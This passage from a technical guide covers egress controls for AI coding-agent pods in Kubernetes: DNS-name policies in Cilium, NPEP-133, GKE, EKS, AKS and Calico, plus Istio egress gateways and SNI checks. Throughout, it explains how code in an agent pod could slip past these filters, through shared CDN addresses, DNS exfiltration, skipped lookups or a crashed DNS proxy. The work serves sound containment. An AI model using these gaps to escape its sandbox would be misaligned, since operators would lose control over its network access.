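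One loose policy can affect other pods. Cilium tracks lookups per pod, but it puts the results from all pods on a node in a shared cache and applies policy from that cache. If one pod gets a false address for github.com, every pod on the node that is allowed to reach github.com can connect to that address. Cilium's notes describe this sharing as a leak that remains for historical reasons. The shared cache also complicates testing, because a pod may connect without doing its own lookup if another pod on the node has recently looked up the same name.

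Even if the resolver returns the correct records, the domain's owner chooses the addresses in them and could point an allowed name at an internal address, such as the metadata endpoint. This is unlikely for pypi.org but more plausible if a wildcard rule covers a domain where strangers can create records. Cilium's `egressDeny` rules take priority over allow rules, so denying 169.254.0.0/16 should block access to the metadata endpoint whatever DNS returns.

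### The proposed standard, NPEP-133

NPEP-133 would let administrators write much the same policy without a plugin-specific object. Its status is "Implementable", so developers can build it. The proposal marks the field for DNS names as experimental and classes it as extended support, so a cluster that supports ClusterNetworkPolicy may not support it.

The proposal adds a `domainNames` list to the destinations in an egress rule. For the coding agent, a policy could look like this:

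```yaml
apiVersion: policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha2
kind: ClusterNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
spec:
  tier: Admin
  priority: 55
  subject:
    namespaces:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agents
  egress:
  - name: allow-named-hosts
    action: Accept
    to:
    - domainNames:
      - "api.anthropic.com"
      - "github.com"
      - "pypi.org"
      - "files.pythonhosted.org"
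    protocols:
    - tcp:
        destinationPort:
          number: 443
  - name: deny-the-rest
    action: Deny
    to:
    - networks:
      - "0.0.0.0/0"
      - "::/0"
```

An Accept rule for a name doesn't let a pod query DNS. Kubernetes recommends allowing DNS in a separate policy that takes precedence over any deny rule. That policy could have priority 50, for example, since lower numbers take precedence. The proposal also shows the final deny rule in the Baseline tier, which applies only if no higher rule or NetworkPolicy has already allowed or denied the traffic. The Admin tier is safer for agent pods, because a NetworkPolicy in the agent's namespace can't override a deny rule there.

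Each `domainNames` list can hold up to 25 names, which is plenty for the coding agent. An operator who needs more can add another destination entry to the rule. A wildcard can appear only at the start of a name and matches one or more whole labels, the parts between the dots. So `*.github.com` would cover both `api.github.com` and `a.b.github.com`, whereas in Cilium it covers only `api.github.com`. An operator who copies wildcard patterns from a Cilium policy into the standard object would allow more hosts than before.

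A plugin must support at least 100 addresses for each name, including each individual name that a wildcard matches. When a DNS record's lifetime ends, the plugin should block new connections to that address but leave existing ones open. If the pod looks up the name again, the plugin should restart the lifetime. The proposal also permits a grace period, because clients and DNS servers don't all drop old answers at the same time.

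Many hostnames are aliases, which DNS stores as CNAME records. In the proposal's example, www.kubernetes.io is an alias for kubernetes.io, which has the address 147.75.40.148. If one DNS response contains both the alias and the address, the plugin can allow the address under a rule for www.kubernetes.io. If the pod needs a second query to get the address, the plugin may block the connection, because it isn't required to combine separate responses. Resolvers commonly return the whole chain at once, so a rule usually needs only the name the program uses. If a rule fails for one particular host, an alias may be the cause.

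Every plugin has to document which DNS server it treats as authoritative, and a plugin that reads DNS responses from the network must trust only that server's responses. If a pod queries a different server, such as Google's 8.8.8.8, the plugin ignores the response and the connection fails. The proposal recommends that plugin developers consider DNSSEC, which authenticates DNS records with signatures, to protect against forged responses, but doesn't require it.

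NPEP-133 explicitly rules out filtering lookups. A pod that may connect only to kubernetes.io must still be able to resolve wikipedia.org. This keeps the feature simple and avoids the problem with musl, but an operator who moves from Cilium's policy to the standard one loses the limit on data sent through DNS. They would have to restrict names elsewhere, for example in CoreDNS.

### Why the proposal permits only Accept rules

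ClusterNetworkPolicy has three actions: Accept, Deny and Pass, which leaves the decision to later policies. NPEP-133 permits DNS names only in Accept rules. It excludes Pass because no existing plugin supports names with it and there is little demand. It excludes Deny because a plugin may not have every address of a name, so a Deny rule could let traffic through to a forbidden site. An Accept rule missing the same addresses would only block valid traffic.

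That is right about missing addresses, but an address list can also admit too much, usually because several sites share one address:

| Problem with the list | Effect on an Accept rule | Effect on a Deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| An address is missing | Blocks an allowed site | Lets traffic reach a forbidden site |
| An address also serves other sites | Lets traffic reach sites not on the list | Blocks unrelated sites |

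So an Accept rule can fail unsafely too. The proposal acknowledges shared addresses but lists them among its non-goals, which is reasonable for a filter that checks only addresses. Still, an FQDN rule gives a weaker guarantee than its text suggests.

The restriction to Accept still makes sense for untrusted code, because the pod controls its own lookups. Under a Deny rule, code could skip the lookup and connect to the forbidden site by address, and the plugin might have no record that the address belonged to that site. Skipping the lookup doesn't help under an Accept rule. An attacker could still use a server that shares an address with an allowed site, which takes more effort than skipping a lookup but is quite possible on a content delivery network.

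The coding agent's own list has examples of this. If api.anthropic.com and claude.ai share an address, as the records from March and July suggest, an FQDN rule for the API allows traffic to both. Refusing the lookup for claude.ai doesn't prevent this, because code in the pod can connect to the shared address and name claude.ai in the TLS handshake.

PyPI is a more serious case because it uses Fastly, and an attacker could also become a Fastly customer. An FQDN rule opens only the addresses that DNS returned for pypi.org, a much smaller set than all of Fastly's ranges. But servers on a content delivery network often choose the site by the hostname in the request, so an attacker's site may be reachable at one of PyPI's addresses even if its own DNS record points elsewhere.

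FQDN rules suit hosts with their own addresses better than hosts on shared infrastructure. For the coding agent, they are still a big improvement over address ranges, because they update automatically when a host's addresses change and expose far fewer unrelated sites. An operator who must block the agent from everything else on Fastly needs a company package mirror or a proxy that checks the request itself.

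### When the DNS proxy is down

Cilium's DNS proxy runs inside the Cilium agent, so it stops when the agent crashes or restarts. Lookups that the policy redirects to the proxy then fail. According to an advisory reproduced in OSV's *DoS in Cilium agent DNS proxy from crafted DNS responses*, after one such crash existing connections may continue and pods may still open new ones that don't need DNS, but new connections that depend on a lookup may fail.

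While the Cilium agent is down, the coding agent can finish a running download but may not be able to start its next `git clone`. The kernel continues to enforce the last set of rules, so the outage doesn't open the pod to new hosts. However, a policy change may not take effect on that node until the Cilium agent is back, so an operator who needs to cut off a misbehaving AI agent during an outage should delete the pod or isolate the node.

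According to the advisory, an attacker outside the cluster could crash Cilium agents by sending a crafted DNS response to a pod. An AI agent that can look up any name could probably be tricked into requesting such a response, for example by a link in a bug report. A strict list of names the AI agent may look up reduces this risk, but operators should also install the fix.

Cilium's developers are working on a separate proxy that can keep working during such an outage. *Standalone DNS Proxy (alpha)* describes it as a second program on each node that shares the lookups with the built-in proxy. This program receives the DNS rules from the Cilium agent and reports the answers back. In the documented test, an operator breaks the agent by pointing it to a container image that doesn't exist. Lookups for cilium.io should still succeed, and those for example.com should still return REFUSED.

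The standalone proxy can't create identities by itself, so if a pod looks up a new name while the Cilium agent is down, the lookup may succeed but the kernel drops the connection. This would have little effect on a pod that uses the same few hosts all day, but it could block the first coding agent to start on a new node. The feature is in alpha, and the test instructions have operators build it from source. It doesn't yet provide DNS metrics, although Cilium's *Protocol Documentation* defines messages that would carry them and record whether the policy allowed each lookup.

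Another approach is to read DNS answers in the kernel, without the proxy. Microsoft's *Implementing In-Kernel toFQDN Policies with Cilium & eBPF*, a set of conference slides, presents a prototype. The kernel accepts an eBPF program only if it can verify that the program will finish, which makes DNS messages awkward to process. A response can contain any number of answers, and it saves space by replacing repeated names with pointers to earlier parts of the message. The prototype handles multiple answers with a loop function available in Linux since version 5.17.

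Responses too large for one UDP packet are harder to handle because the client repeats the query over TCP, and the eBPF code has to reassemble the message from a stream before reading it. For wildcards, the prototype stores names in reverse, so `*.github.com` becomes a search for names that begin with "moc.buhtig". It supports only simple patterns, and the slides list aliases as a further challenge. The next steps still include removing expired addresses and measuring performance, so there is no evidence yet that the prototype would be faster than the proxy.

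## Choosing a network plugin

Like Cilium, several other products use DNS answers to decide which addresses a pod may reach, but operators can seldom choose freely among them. Managed Kubernetes services install their own network plugin, and replacing it can mean building a new cluster. Most operators therefore have to check whether the features their existing cluster supports are enough to control an agent pod's outbound traffic.

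### The options side by side

GKE, EKS and AKS are the managed Kubernetes services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. On AKS, the relevant plugin is Azure CNI Powered by Cilium.

| Product | Object that takes names | Release status | What `*.example.com` covers | Address limit | DNS server | Cluster-wide form | Licence or price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cilium | `CiliumNetworkPolicy` | Stable API (`v2`) | One level; `**.` covers all levels | 50 or 1,000 per name and pod, adjustable | Any, but cluster DNS is safest | `CiliumClusterwideNetworkPolicy` | Open source |
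| Calico Cloud, Calico Enterprise | Calico's own `NetworkPolicy` | Stable API (`v3`) | All levels | None stated | Trusted list, by default the cluster's DNS | `GlobalNetworkPolicy` | Commercial |
| GKE Dataplane V2 | `FQDNNetworkPolicy` | Alpha API (`v1alpha1`) | One level | 50 per policy, 100 per hostname | kube-dns or Cloud DNS only | None documented | No separate price stated |
| EKS Auto Mode | `ApplicationNetworkPolicy` | Alpha API (`v1alpha1`), launched December 2025 | Apparently all levels | None stated | CoreDNS, then Amazon's Route 53 | `ClusterNetworkPolicy` | Part of Auto Mode, which has its own fee |
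| Azure CNI Powered by Cilium | `CiliumNetworkPolicy` | Stable API (`v2`) | All levels according to Microsoft, one in upstream Cilium | None stated | Node-local DNS doesn't work | `CiliumClusterwideNetworkPolicy` | Paid add-on |

An alpha API can change in ways that break existing manifests, so operators on GKE and EKS may have to rewrite their policies after an upgrade. An alpha API doesn't by itself mean that the vendor treats the feature as a preview. AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced the EKS feature for all commercial regions. Google's position is less clear. *Default-deny egress on GKE Dataplane V2* (2026) called FQDNNetworkPolicy a preview without a service guarantee, but its author retracted the page after finding that the cluster didn't run on GKE. The requirements in Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies*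 don't mention a preview.

Antrea, another open-source plugin, has an `fqdn` field in its own namespaced and cluster-wide policies. OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes distribution, has EgressFirewall, which has a `dnsName` field. EgressFirewall has no pod selector and applies to a whole namespace, so the agent should have its own namespace. It checks its rules in order and stops at the first match, so an allowlist must end with a rule that denies everything else. It covers only traffic that leaves the cluster, so a NetworkPolicy still has to block the agent's traffic to other pods.

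### Calico's free and commercial editions

Tigera offers Calico in a free edition, Calico Open Source, and two commercial editions, Calico Enterprise and Calico Cloud. Calico Cloud is the hosted, pay-as-you-go version of Enterprise, according to Tigera's *About Calico Cloud*. Domain rules are a commercial feature, which Tigera documents for Calico Cloud in *DNS policy* and also documents for Calico Enterprise. The new features and enhancements in the *Calico Open Source 3.33 release notes* don't include domain rules.

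The free edition can still enforce cluster-wide deny rules. Tigera's *What's New in Calico v3.32* announced support for ClusterNetworkPolicy, which an operator could use to block the metadata endpoint for every agent namespace. The same release stopped enforcing two older objects, AdminNetworkPolicy and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy. An operator who blocked the endpoint with one of those must convert the policy before upgrading, or the block will stop working.

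In version 3.23 and later, existing policies stay in force after a Calico Enterprise licence expires, according to Tigera's *Calico Enterprise 3.23 release notes*. However, Calico's resources become read-only and log forwarding stops. The agent pod stays confined, but the operator can't remove a host from its allowlist or collect new records of blocked connections.

Calico also differs in how it handles the first connection after a DNS lookup. It defaults to `DelayDeniedPacket` on its iptables and nftables data planes. With eBPF, it defaults to `Inline` on newer kernels (generally 5.17 and later) and to `NoDelay` on older ones. Under `NoDelay`, a new pod sometimes fails to reach an allowed domain because Calico hasn't finished processing the rule. Coding agents often clone a repository as soon as they start, so in this mode they should retry failed connections.

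### One allowlist and one wildcard in two products

Suppose the coding agent also uses two company package mirrors, `pypi.example.com` and `pypi.eu.example.com`, and the operator covers both with `*.example.com`. On GKE, the policy would be:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.gke.io/v1alpha1
kind: FQDNNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
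      app: agent
  egress:
  - matches:
    - name: "api.anthropic.com"
    - name: "github.com"
    - name: "pypi.org"
    - name: "files.pythonhosted.org"
    - pattern: "*.example.com"
    ports:
    - protocol: "TCP"
      port: 443
```

In Calico Cloud or Enterprise, the same list goes under `domains`:

```yaml
apiVersion: projectcalico.org/v3
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
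  namespace: agents
spec:
  order: 1
  selector: app == 'agent'
  types:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - action: Allow
    protocol: TCP
    destination:
      domains:
      - api.anthropic.com
      - github.com
      - pypi.org
      - files.pythonhosted.org
      - '*.example.com'
      ports:
      - 443
```

Both examples rely on the `deny-all-but-dns` NetworkPolicy from earlier to allow lookups and to confine any pod that lacks the `app: agent` label.

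The two policies look equivalent, but only the Calico version gives the agent both mirrors:

| Hostname | GKE | Calico |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `pypi.example.com` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `pypi.eu.example.com` | Blocked | Allowed |

An asterisk stands for one level of the domain name in GKE and Cilium, but for one or more levels in Calico and in the proposed `domainNames` field for ClusterNetworkPolicy. An operator who moves the list from Calico to GKE will see installs from the second mirror fail and can add the missing name. Moving the list from GKE to Calico produces no error, so the operator has no reason to notice that the agent can now reach every deeper subdomain of example.com.

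The other two vendors are less clear about how many levels an asterisk covers. Microsoft says `*.example.com` covers all subdomains, although upstream Cilium limits it to one level. Microsoft's workaround for Alpine images uses a separate pattern for each extra level, which suggests that the upstream limit applies. AWS advises customers to replace `*.amazonaws.com` with exact names such as `s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`. That name is two levels down, so the advice makes sense only if the asterisk covers more than one level. Exact names avoid this uncertainty, and the coding agent has few enough hosts to make listing them practical.

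Products also differ in where they allow an asterisk. Cilium accepts `part*ial.com`, and Azure accepts `app*.example.com`. Calico rejects an asterisk that fills only part of a level, more than one asterisk in a name, and an asterisk at the end.

The DNS rule in Tigera's sample policies allows UDP port 53 to every destination and needs to be narrowed before anyone uses the policies for an agent. Calico ignores answers from servers it doesn't trust, but the pod could still send data to an attacker's server in its queries. The `deny-all-but-dns` policy avoids this by allowing DNS traffic only to the cluster's DNS pods, as long as no other policy opens port 53 more widely.

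### What GKE's limits count

Google says an FQDNNetworkPolicy can resolve to at most 50 IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and it also sets a quota of 100 addresses per hostname. Read literally, the first limit counts addresses across all hostnames in a policy, so no hostname could reach 100 within a single policy. Google doesn't explain how the two limits fit together. The retracted GKE page describes the 50 as a limit on each lookup, which would be consistent with a larger total per hostname, but it gives no evidence for this reading.

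The literal reading is safer for planning. Each of the coding agent's four names usually resolves to only a few addresses, so the list should fit under either reading. A wildcard covering a large storage service might not fit. Because GKE policies are additive, an operator who reaches the limit can try dividing the names among several policies.

For an agent, it matters more that GKE's FQDNNetworkPolicy doesn't restrict DNS lookups. `dig` works for any domain, so code in the pod can send data out through DNS. On another cluster, the operator could restrict names in CoreDNS, but GKE's feature supports only the standard kube-dns or Cloud DNS. The restriction therefore has to come from Cloud DNS or from a design in which the pod doesn't need to resolve outside names.

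Google Cloud APIs share a range of addresses, and Google Cloud warns that a rule allowing `compute.googleapis.com` also lets the pod reach the others. A rule allowing one of Google's model APIs would presumably also let the agent reach the other APIs, including Cloud Storage. An attacker with a storage bucket and credentials for it could then collect data from the agent using only allowed addresses.

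Dataplane V2 is Google's managed version of Cilium, but the CiliumNetworkPolicy from the previous section may not work on it. According to the retracted page, Dataplane V2 leaves out some of Cilium's policy objects, including `toFQDNs`, and Google doesn't support running a second copy of Cilium beside it. The retraction concerns the cluster, not this claim, but the page is still weak evidence. A GKE operator should plan to use FQDNNetworkPolicy, which doesn't work with Cloud Service Mesh, Windows nodes or transparent encryption between nodes.

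### Cilium under another provider's control

AKS uses Cilium's policy objects, but a policy that works on upstream Cilium may fail there because Azure doesn't accept a bare `*` in the DNS section. The first version of the coding agent's Cilium policy used that pattern to permit all lookups, so on AKS the operator has to use the strict version with four names. The strict version is also better for an agent pod.

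Domain rules on AKS require Kubernetes 1.29 or later and Advanced Container Networking Services, a paid add-on. They don't work with node-local DNS, a cache that some clusters run on each node to speed up lookups. Microsoft warns that performance may drop for pods that handle more than 1,000 requests per second. A single coding agent is unlikely to come near that rate.

In return, AKS customers get a DNS proxy that runs as a separate program on each node, so lookups continue if the Cilium agent stops. This feature is still in alpha in upstream Cilium. Azure blocks domain policies if someone disables the add-on's security features.

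CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI computing, also manages Cilium for its customers. Domain rules there need `enable-bpf-tproxy` set to `false`, which isn't the default, and customers must open a support ticket to change it. CoreWeave's *Cilium network policy on CKS* warns that applying a `toFQDNs` policy before the change can break DNS resolution entirely. After CoreWeave changes the setting, Cilium has to restart on every node.

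The DNS selector also needs to change on CoreWeave, which serves lookups from pods labelled `node-local-dns`. Most Cilium examples select `kube-dns`, so a policy copied from them won't match those pods.

CoreWeave also tells customers that any default-deny policy should allow all ports on 100.124.0.0/18, a range of 16,384 addresses, because `kubectl` and DNS depend on services there. An agent pod needs DNS but not `kubectl`, so its operator should try a narrower rule in the agent's namespace before allowing the whole range.

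CoreWeave recommends trying new policies in Cilium's audit mode, which logs violations without blocking them. The setting applies to the whole cluster, so it also stops Cilium from enforcing existing policies. This makes it unsafe to turn on while untrusted agents are running.

### Domain rules or gVisor on EKS

An agent pod on EKS can't have both AWS's own domain rules and gVisor, a container runtime that keeps untrusted code away from the node's kernel. ApplicationNetworkPolicy enforces domain rules only on nodes launched by Auto Mode, in which AWS creates and manages the nodes. On standard EKS, customers manage the nodes themselves. gVisor requires extra software on the node, and AWS Labs' *Agent Sandbox on EKS* explains that Auto Mode provides no way to install it.

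Auto Mode is the simpler of the two. The policy is a standard NetworkPolicy with one extra field:

```yaml
  egress:
  - to:
    - domainNames:
      - "api.anthropic.com"
      - "github.com"
      - "pypi.org"
      - "files.pythonhosted.org"
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 443
```

According to AWS's *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode*, a DNS proxy checks every lookup against the list of allowed names, so requests for other names never reach CoreDNS. GKE has no such check. In Auto Mode, the operator must first enable the network policy controller through a ConfigMap. A NodeClass, the object that configures Auto Mode's machines, can then set the default to deny and log policy events.

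In *DNS-Based Egress Control in EKS Using Application Network Policies*, Sivvam (2025) built a working policy for github.com, but it blocked DNS until a second policy allowed port 53. `deny-all-but-dns` can serve as the second policy, though Sivvam's allows port 53 to every pod in `kube-system`, not just those with the DNS label. The two policies must have different names. If an ApplicationNetworkPolicy and a NetworkPolicy in the same namespace share a name, Kubernetes accepts both without an error, but the resulting rules may match neither policy.

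Mixing both kinds of node in one cluster doesn't avoid the trade-off, because a gVisor pod has to run on a node that the customer manages, where the domain rules have no effect. The operator of a mixed cluster should restrict agent pods that depend on domain rules to Auto Mode nodes.

Standard EKS can have both protections if the operator adds Cilium to the AWS network plugin, an arrangement called chaining. The AWS plugin creates the pod's network interface and assigns its address, then calls Cilium, which attaches eBPF programs to that interface and enforces policy. Cilium's *AWS VPC CNI plugin* lists four settings for the installation, written here as a values file for Helm, the Kubernetes package manager:

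```yaml
cni:
  chainingMode: aws-cni
  exclusive: false
enableIPv4Masquerade: false
routingMode: native
```

The first setting turns on chaining, and the second leaves the AWS plugin's configuration in place. The last two turn off address rewriting and tunnelling, which Cilium doesn't need here because Amazon's network can route to pod addresses directly. Any pod that was running before Cilium was installed, including an agent's, stays unfiltered until it restarts.

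Cilium warns that chaining may limit some advanced features. Domain rules appear to work, since Cilium's connectivity check for this set-up includes a pod that tests one. AWS Labs combines chained Cilium with gVisor in a reference deployment, whose main settings are `enable_cilium = true` and `enable_eks_auto_mode = false`. A test script runs a sample agent and checks that it can install a package from PyPI, call a model through Amazon Bedrock and run code, but cannot reach an unlisted domain name or an unlisted IP address.

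This arrangement takes more work to run. The team has to maintain the start-up script that installs gVisor on each new node, and it has to upgrade Cilium alongside the AWS plugin. The first gVisor pod on each new node takes about 60 to 90 seconds to start, according to AWS Labs. Support may also be narrower. AWS's *Configure Kubernetes Network Policies for hybrid nodes* states that AWS doesn't support CiliumNetworkPolicy on those nodes, which are a customer's own machines joined to an EKS cluster. A team that chains Cilium on ordinary nodes should find out who will help when it fails.

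For an agent that runs model-written code, the chained arrangement is worth that work. A pod on Auto Mode shares the node's kernel, so code that exploits a kernel flaw may take over the node, including the filter that enforces the allowlist. gVisor makes such an escape much harder, but if there is no egress rule, code under gVisor can send the repository anywhere without an exploit. If a team can't run Cilium and has to choose between gVisor and Auto Mode, Auto Mode suits agents that run mostly the company's own code.

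A cluster can also combine gVisor with hostname filtering without Cilium if an egress proxy checks the hostnames. The agent's policy then only has to allow DNS and the proxy, which a standard NetworkPolicy can do. AWS's own plugin enforces NetworkPolicies on standard EKS, but two of its limits could leave an agent pod unfiltered.

AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* states that policies don't apply to standalone pods, those with no owner such as a Deployment. They therefore wouldn't cover pods created by a script that starts one bare pod per task. This limit may not hold in Auto Mode, because Sivvam's example there selects the label that `kubectl run` puts on a standalone pod. The plugin also filters only a pod's primary network interface. In an IPv6 cluster with `ENABLE_V4_EGRESS` turned on, IPv4 traffic leaves through a second interface, so the policy doesn't cover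 it.

### Starting from the cluster at hand

The first step is to find out which plugin the cluster runs. `kubectl get pods -A` usually shows it, with names such as `cilium`, `calico-node`, `antrea-agent`, `aws-node` or, on GKE Dataplane V2, `anetd`. Skipping this step can waste a lot of effort. The retracted GKE page compared seven options for a cluster that turned out to run k3s, a small Kubernetes distribution, with Flannel as its plugin. Flannel doesn't enforce NetworkPolicy, but k3s includes a separate component, kube-router, that does.

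The operator should next decide whether domain rules are enough. These rules can't distinguish between two sites that share an IP address, or between a `git clone` and a `git push`. If either distinction matters, the operator should plan for an egress proxy. The plugin then only has to enforce standard NetworkPolicy, so almost any cluster will work.

If domain rules are enough, the existing cluster mostly determines the next step:

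| Existing cluster | What to do |
|---|---|
| Self-managed, with Cilium | Use `toFQDNs` and a strict list of lookups |
| CoreWeave | Ask support to change `enable-bpf-tproxy`, wait for the restart, then apply the policy with the `node-local-dns` selector |
| AKS with Azure CNI Powered by Cilium | Buy the add-on, turn off node-local DNS and list the exact names |
| GKE with Dataplane V2 | Enable FQDNNetworkPolicy and restrict lookups separately |
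| EKS, gVisor required | Use standard EKS with chained Cilium |
| EKS, gVisor not required | Use Auto Mode and ApplicationNetworkPolicy |
| Calico Cloud or Enterprise | Use `domains`, and allow port 53 only to the cluster's DNS |
| Calico Open Source | Buy a commercial edition or use an egress proxy |
| OpenShift | Give the agent its own namespace and end its EgressFirewall with a deny rule |
| Antrea | Use the `fqdn` field, after testing how far a wildcard reaches |
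| Flannel or another plugin without domain rules | Use an egress proxy, or build a new cluster with Cilium |

Changing the policy engine on a live cluster can leave the old engine's rules on the nodes, still filtering traffic, if the old engine stops abruptly. AWS recommends replacing every node that ran the old engine, and agent pods should move only to the new nodes.

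## Service meshes and egress gateways

A service mesh is a set of proxies that carry the traffic of a cluster's applications, usually so that operators can encrypt it, log it and control which application may call which. Istio and Linkerd are open-source meshes. Unlike address rules, a mesh's proxies can read the hostname on each connection from an agent pod, and they can send a program's traffic through a shared gateway even if the program isn't configured to use one.

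### Interception in the pod or on the node

In Istio's older design, every pod gets a second container, called a sidecar, which runs the Envoy proxy. Istio also adds redirection rules to the pod's network namespace, the private set of interfaces and rules that Linux gives the pod. When pip opens a connection to pypi.org, those rules divert it to Envoy. Envoy reads the first bytes, picks a destination and opens its own connection there.

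The rules divert only TCP. According to Istio's *Security Best Practices*, UDP and ICMP packets bypass the proxy, and pod settings can exempt TCP ports too. The annotation `traffic.sidecar.istio.io/excludeOutboundPorts: "443"` would exempt nearly all of a coding agent's outbound traffic.

Ambient mode, Istio's newer design, moves the proxy's work out of the agent pod and divides it between two components, as CNCF's *Use Envoy Gateway as the unified ingress gateway and waypoint proxy* (2025) describes. A program called ztunnel runs on each node and secures connections between pods. A waypoint, a separate proxy in its own pod, handles rules that depend on HTTP. Istio's *Ztunnel traffic redirection* explains that although ztunnel runs outside the agent pod, it captures traffic inside the pod's network namespace, so it works with any network plugin.

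Ambient mode is the safer design for untrusted code. Istio's *Security Model* puts a sidecar and its application inside one trust boundary and advises operators to assume that an attacker who controls one controls the other. Code in the pod can alter the proxy through its admin interface, or copy the private key that proves the pod's identity and use it elsewhere. In ambient mode, ztunnel holds that key, but a compromised ztunnel exposes the keys of every pod on its node.

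### Registering the agent's hosts

Istio keeps a registry of the services it can route to, which initially contains only the cluster's own. In sidecar mode, a setting called `outboundTrafficPolicy` controls what happens to connections to any other destination. The default, `ALLOW_ANY`, lets them through. `REGISTRY_ONLY` blocks them. (Version 1.31 of Istio added `ALLOW_ANY_DYNAMIC_DNS`, which is no stricter than the default.)

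In Istio's *Accessing External Services*, switching to `REGISTRY_ONLY` makes requests to www.google.com and edition.cnn.com fail with curl's exit code 35. This code means a TLS error, so someone debugging an agent may look for a certificate problem. Adding a ServiceEntry, the object that registers an outside host, makes the Google request succeed again.

In ambient mode, ztunnel ignores `outboundTrafficPolicy` and lets traffic to unregistered hosts through, according to *Migrate egress controls from sidecar to ambient*, from the vendor Solo.io. A team that moves from sidecars to ambient mode and keeps its old settings therefore stops blocking those hosts, without getting an error. Solo.io's paid distribution can make ztunnel refuse unregistered destinations. With the open-source version, the operator needs a NetworkPolicy to block them.

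In ambient mode, a waypoint can serve as the egress gateway, the shared proxy for outbound traffic. The next example follows the method in Ambient Mesh's *Controlling mesh egress*. These commands create a namespace for the gateway, enrol it in the mesh and start the proxy:

```
kubectl create namespace istio-egress
kubectl label namespace istio-egress istio.io/dataplane-mode=ambient
istioctl waypoint apply --enroll-namespace \
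  --name egress-gateway --namespace istio-egress
```

The `agents` namespace needs the same label. The operator then registers the coding agent's four hosts:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.istio.io/v1
kind: ServiceEntry
metadata:
  name: coding-agent-hosts
  namespace: istio-egress
spec:
  location: MESH_EXTERNAL
  resolution: DNS
  hosts:
  - api.anthropic.com
  - github.com
  - pypi.org
  - files.pythonhosted.org
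  ports:
  - name: tls
    number: 443
    protocol: TLS
```

Because the ServiceEntry is in the gateway's namespace, Istio sends traffic for the hosts it lists through the gateway. The line `resolution: DNS` makes the proxy look up each host itself. Wildcard names don't work in this arrangement, but the list doesn't need them because it contains four exact names.

A second object states who may use these hosts:

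```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: coding-agent-only
  namespace: istio-egress
spec:
  targetRefs:
  - group: networking.istio.io
    kind: ServiceEntry
    name: coding-agent-hosts
  action: ALLOW
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals:
        - cluster.local/ns/agents/sa/coding-agent
```

The `principals` entry in the AuthorizationPolicy makes the gateway accept traffic only from pods in the `agents` namespace that run as the `coding-agent` service account. The policy has to be applied at the gateway because Istio's authorization policies cover only traffic arriving at a proxy, and the mesh has no equivalent for traffic leaving a pod.

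Pods that share a service account share an identity in the mesh, according to *Solo Enterprise for Istio 1.30*. A research agent and a coding agent that both run as `default` would be allowed to reach the same hosts, so each kind of agent needs its own service account.

Someone who can create Istio routing objects in one namespace can redirect or drop traffic from other namespaces, so agents and their developers shouldn't have permission to create them.

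### What the proxy can match on

A proxy can read less of a request if the program encrypted it before sending it. Istio's *Egress Gateways* shows the gateway's log entries for requests to the same CNN page over HTTP and HTTPS. The HTTP entry contains `GET /politics` and the hostname from the Host header. In the HTTPS entry, dashes replace the method, path and protocol, and the hostname comes from the SNI field of the TLS handshake.

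The HTTPS entry also records how much data went each way, in one case 839 bytes from the client and about 2.5 million bytes back. A clone or a package install should likewise receive far more than it sends. If an agent sends far more to github.com than it receives, it may be pushing code, and someone should investigate, although the data has already left by the time the entry is written.

With sidecars, the SNI selects the route. This excerpt from a VirtualService, Istio's routing object, adapts the documented example to PyPI:

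```yaml
  tls:
  - match:
    - gateways: [mesh]
      port: 443
      sniHosts: [pypi.org]
    route:
    - destination:
        host: istio-egressgateway.istio-system.svc.cluster.local
        port:
          number: 443
  - match:
    - gateways: [istio-egressgateway]
      port: 443
      sniHosts: [pypi.org]
    route:
    - destination:
        host: pypi.org
        port:
          number: 443
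```

The word `mesh` stands for all sidecars, so the first rule sends connections that name pypi.org from the pod to the gateway, and the second sends them on to PyPI. A separate Gateway object opens the port and sets TLS to `PASSTHROUGH`, so the traffic stays encrypted from pip to PyPI.

This version can't admit callers by service account because pip's own TLS session reaches the gateway without a mesh certificate to identify the caller. Istio's *SNI Monitoring and Policies for TLS Egress Traffic* (2019) combined checks on the service account and the SNI hostname. For example, one service account could reach Wikipedia in English and Spanish but not in French. Combining the checks requires a second layer of encryption between the sidecar and the gateway, which ambient mode adds automatically.

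Rules on methods and paths work only where the proxy handles unencrypted HTTP. The program can send plain HTTP and have the gateway add TLS on the way out. In Ambient Mesh's walk-through of this setup, a policy allows most pods only `GET /get` on httpbin.org, and a POST returns "RBAC: access denied". The setup is awkward for a coding agent because git and pip use `https://` addresses, which someone would have to rewrite. Istio also warns that the gateway's TLS settings should include the SNI and the names to expect in the server's certificate, but the walk-through sets neither. The alternative is a proxy that decrypts the agent's TLS.

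A rule that denies a path can still be bypassed by spelling the path differently. In an example from Istio, a policy denies `/data/secret`, but a request for `/data//secret` gets past it, and many servers treat the two paths as the same. A rule that lists the permitted paths is safer because it refuses unexpected spellings.

### Two sites on one address

An FQDN rule resolves a name to a list of addresses, and the filter then compares only addresses. A slide in *Application-Layer Egress Control in Kubernetes* (Fox, 2023) shows two made-up hosts, api.kadath.io and api.leng.com, behind one address. An address rule that admits the first also admits the second. But each TLS handshake carries its own hostname in the SNI, so a proxy can forward one connection and close the other. A proxy could also separate api.anthropic.com from claude.ai this way. The two hosts shared an address in the records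 from March and July.

Cilium can make the same check without a mesh. Rajahalme, a Cilium developer, added a `serverNames` field to its policies that restricts the SNI. It sits beside the ports:

```yaml
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: api.anthropic.com
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
      serverNames:
      - api.anthropic.com
```

A connection now needs both an address that DNS returned for the host and the right name in the TLS handshake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this kind of check in one configuration of Hawk, its evaluation platform. In that configuration, Cilium checks the TLS name on port 443 and the Host header on port 80, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*.

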